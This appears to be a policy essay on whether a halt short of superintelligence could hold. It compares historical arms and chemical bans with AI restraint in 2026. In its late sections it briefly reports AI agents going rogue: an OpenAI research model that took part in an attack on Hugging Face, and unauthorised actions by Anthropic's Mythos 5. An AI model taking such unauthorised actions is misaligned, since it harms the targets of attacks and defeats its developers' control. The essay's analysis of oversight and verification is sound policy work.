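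A permanent stop would avoid the 10% risk, but its own risk would keep adding up. That risk would reach 10% in about a thousand years if it were 1% a century, or in one century if it were 10%. With these invented numbers, the case for a permanent stop depends heavily on how well ordinary AI protects dictators.

It also matters which countries become dictatorships. If small states became dictatorships during a stop, their people would suffer, but those states would have little influence over superintelligence. The decision to lift the stop would rest mainly with the United States and China, and China's government is already authoritarian. If the United States had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent dictatorship, it would have a 26% chance of being one after 30 years. If that happened, two dictatorships might decide when to build superintelligence and whom it should obey.

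A race would leave that decision to whoever held power in the next few years. This is an advantage only if today's leaders and the heads of today's AI companies are more trustworthy than their successors would be after a stop. A stop would at least give people time to pass laws about who may control such a system, but the laws would be useful only if the country still had courts that could enforce them.

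## How restraint has fared in practice

The arguments for and against a stop depend on payoffs and speeds that nobody has measured. Earlier technologies offer a different kind of evidence. Governments and companies have often chosen not to build things they could have built, sometimes alone and sometimes by treaty, and in 2026 a few of them began to hold back AI.

### Technologies that people gave up

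Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Worries about risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. In the early 1990s, the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

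Restraint like this looks rarer than it is. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent and pay little attention to those that nobody built, and some governments may have dropped projects without leaving any public record. When a government is known to have given something up, people tend to assume that it would never have worked.

Many of these cases are still weak evidence about superintelligence. Some projects ended because they cost too much, looked unlikely to work, or were caught in fights between officials. Projects were also easier to cancel when one institution controlled them and they would earn nothing for years. AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another and earn money from each new model. The bans that many countries accepted together, even though some had reasons to cheat, are better comparisons.

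### Four bans and who broke them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments got solid evidence of the whole programme only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

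The ban on biological weapons survived because the United States did not want them. It had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons, and did not restart it after learning of the Soviet one. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

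The first attempt to stop nuclear weapons altogether failed. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled the world's atomic industry. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and would not accept the proposed inspections and penalties. It tested its own bomb three years later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. International inspectors check the nuclear material that members declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme through the 1980s, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons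 today, whereas John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

The two superpowers also limited their own arsenals and missile defences, at first relying on satellites to check each other. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States could safely wait because it had thousands of warheads and the radar did not threaten them. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that nuclear limits were stable because both sides kept so many weapons.

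The Montreal Protocol has had the best results. Since 1989 it has phased out nearly all production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country now belongs to it. Governments report their own production and trade, and members may not trade the chemicals with outsiders. The most serious known breach began in about 2012, when emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose when they should have been falling. Scientists noticed the rise in air samples, reported it in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, where factories were breaking Chinese law. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back.

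Limiting CFCs was easier because chemical companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits while it was developing replacements. Ordinary AI could make stopping short of superintelligence easier in the same way, by giving AI companies something to sell. But ordinary AI can also help to build superintelligence, whereas CFC substitutes don't help anyone make CFCs.

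Human reproductive cloning, producing a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, became a realistic prospect after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Dozens of countries banned it, and a Council of Europe treaty forbids it. A 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding, and no international body carries out inspections. Nobody has confirmed a case in almost 30 years. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence.

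Cloning, however, is easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and hardly anyone would gain money or power from a cloned child. The related taboo on altering embryos' genes, which MIRI's Malo Bourgon offers as a model for AI, has already failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

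| Breach | Time before outsiders had proof | What gave it away | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 14 years | A defector | Complained in private, then negotiated visits to laboratories |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Nearly 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspections | Forced Iraq to dismantle it |
| Radar at Krasnoyarsk | None after completion, since satellites saw it being built | Satellites | Protested for six years |
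| CFC-11 production in China | About 6 years | Air samples | Pressed China, which enforced its own law |

In Li Gan's main example, a secret AI project started at the beginning of the pause succeeds in 12 months. The cheapest monitoring that would deter it takes about 31 months on average to detect such a project. Three of the four breaches in the table lasted much longer than that. These cases suggest that a stop would need much faster detection than most earlier bans achieved, though four cases cannot establish a typical delay and the table leaves out undiscovered breaches.

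### Where superintelligence differs

None of these bans required a great power to give up something it did not yet have and expected to be decisive. The closest case is the atomic bomb. Work on it continued even after Allied intelligence had found, by late 1944, that Germany was not close to building one, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Nuclear restraint between the superpowers came only after both had the weapon. Of all the cases in the record, this one best supports the view that a halt short of superintelligence would not last.

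But an atomic bomb does not pursue goals of its own. The Manhattan Project's physicists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead after calculating that it would not. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence today. A government that took this risk seriously would have a reason for restraint that Roosevelt and Truman did not have, so the history of the bomb is weak evidence of how it would behave.

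A large AI data centre, like the radar at Krasnoyarsk, is easier to see than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look just like a vaccine factory. But the data centre's purpose is harder to see, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one use the same chips. Scientists could detect CFC-11 from the Chinese factories without anyone's permission, because the gas spreads through the atmosphere and shows up in air samples. The only such signs of a hidden training run are its power use and heat, and other industries use power and give off heat too.

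Speed may be the biggest difference between AI and these earlier cases. Fourteen years of secret Soviet work on germ weapons did not change the balance of power, and six years of extra CFC-11 only slightly damaged the ozone layer's recovery. Other countries had time to argue, gather evidence and apply pressure. If a breakout in AI took a year or less, that process would be far too slow. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as Michael Mazarr expects, the record is more encouraging.

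### What people said in 2026

AI itself became a test of restraint in 2026, though much of what happened consisted of statements. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by employees of AI companies published on 28 July, asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed for a deliberate slowdown. It did not call for a prohibition, as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had, or ask any company to slow down immediately.

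The signatories were senior but made up a small share of the workforce. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* gives a total of 1,224 and a count by company made on the day of publication.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because the employee counts come from LinkedIn. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent. None of the prominent people on the blog's list are from a Chinese company.

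The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee signed but opposed stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). MIRI's Nate Soares thought the statement's wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would issue a statement about its potential to improve commuting.

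Nobody gave up an advantage by signing the petition. But in a stag hunt each party needs to know that the others would also prefer restraint, and the petition showed publicly that senior people at four rival American companies would, though it showed nothing about China.

The Chinese commerce ministry said China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents.

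The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to an "AI Dialogue". The term "super intelligence" does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The next exchange would take place in November by the Chinese account, and in November or earlier by the American one.

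Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the United States and China would share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that the plan contained no commitment to slow development. When the governments announced the incident channel, Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Almost two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

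Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes somewhat further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. News coverage up to early December mentions no separate session of the dialogue in November, and it is unclear whether the leaders' meeting was meant to count as one.

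The military pledge is worth having, but neither government has explained how the other could check it, and neither gave up any AI development. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead. At Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The side that is behind would be expected to favor coordination, so Xi's position does not show that China would accept inspections.

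MIRI's researchers outline six stages towards a treaty, and the incident channel could become part of the second. Neither the United States nor China has started the third stage, which is to negotiate limits on training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What people did in 2026

The first major act of restraint was compulsory. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers regained access on 1 July. According to Nolan, officials then made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

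Anthropic had to withdraw its best products for 19 days while its rivals kept selling theirs. The episode is weak evidence about an agreement between countries, because no other country had to do anything in return and withdrawing a finished model does not stop anyone from training the next one. It is better evidence about enforcement at home, since it shows that the American government can take a leading company's models off the market and that the company will comply. It also shows how quickly a government can reverse its policy. Nolan describes the policy of those months as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency.

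Two companies then paused some of their work after accidents. OpenAI shut down and locked away the unreleased research model that had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. It was the second leading company to reveal such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

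These pauses count against the strongest claim about competition, that it makes it impossible for a company to slow down alone. Anthropic gave up several weeks of training without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. But a company whose models have just attacked somebody has selfish reasons to stop and fix them, such as avoiding lawsuits and regulation. A lasting stop would require restraint even when nothing had recently gone wrong.

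Anthropic's next delay came closer to that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay could use up half of it.

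Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be an outrageous deception and that someone inside the company would expose it. A third said that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and that safety problems had slowed OpenAI about as much that autumn. If that is right, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI, its closest rival.

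The benefit to the world also seems small. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. For the same reason, the delay probably shortens the company's lead by less than six weeks.

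Anthropic is also trying a waiting period, which may matter more. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates how much these rules would delay two milestones if developers followed them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
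|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The waiting period has a larger effect than the delay to pretraining because it recurs with each new model and interrupts the loop in which AI improves AI. A single company that kept the waiting period for long would fall behind any rival that did not, so Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence of whether the company would continue under pressure.

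Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He hopes rivals will copy its safety practices because good researchers prefer to work for careful companies. There is some evidence that these practices spread. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and has begun to do so. The White House's accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead much less than a halt would. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on capability, which would bind a company only once others had accepted them.

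All of these acts lasted days or weeks, and none committed China to anything. Amodei would support a full pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China. The six weeks are a minimum, so in January Anthropic will have to decide whether its security and alignment meet the higher standard it has set. If they do not, it can lower the standard or keep waiting while its rivals train.
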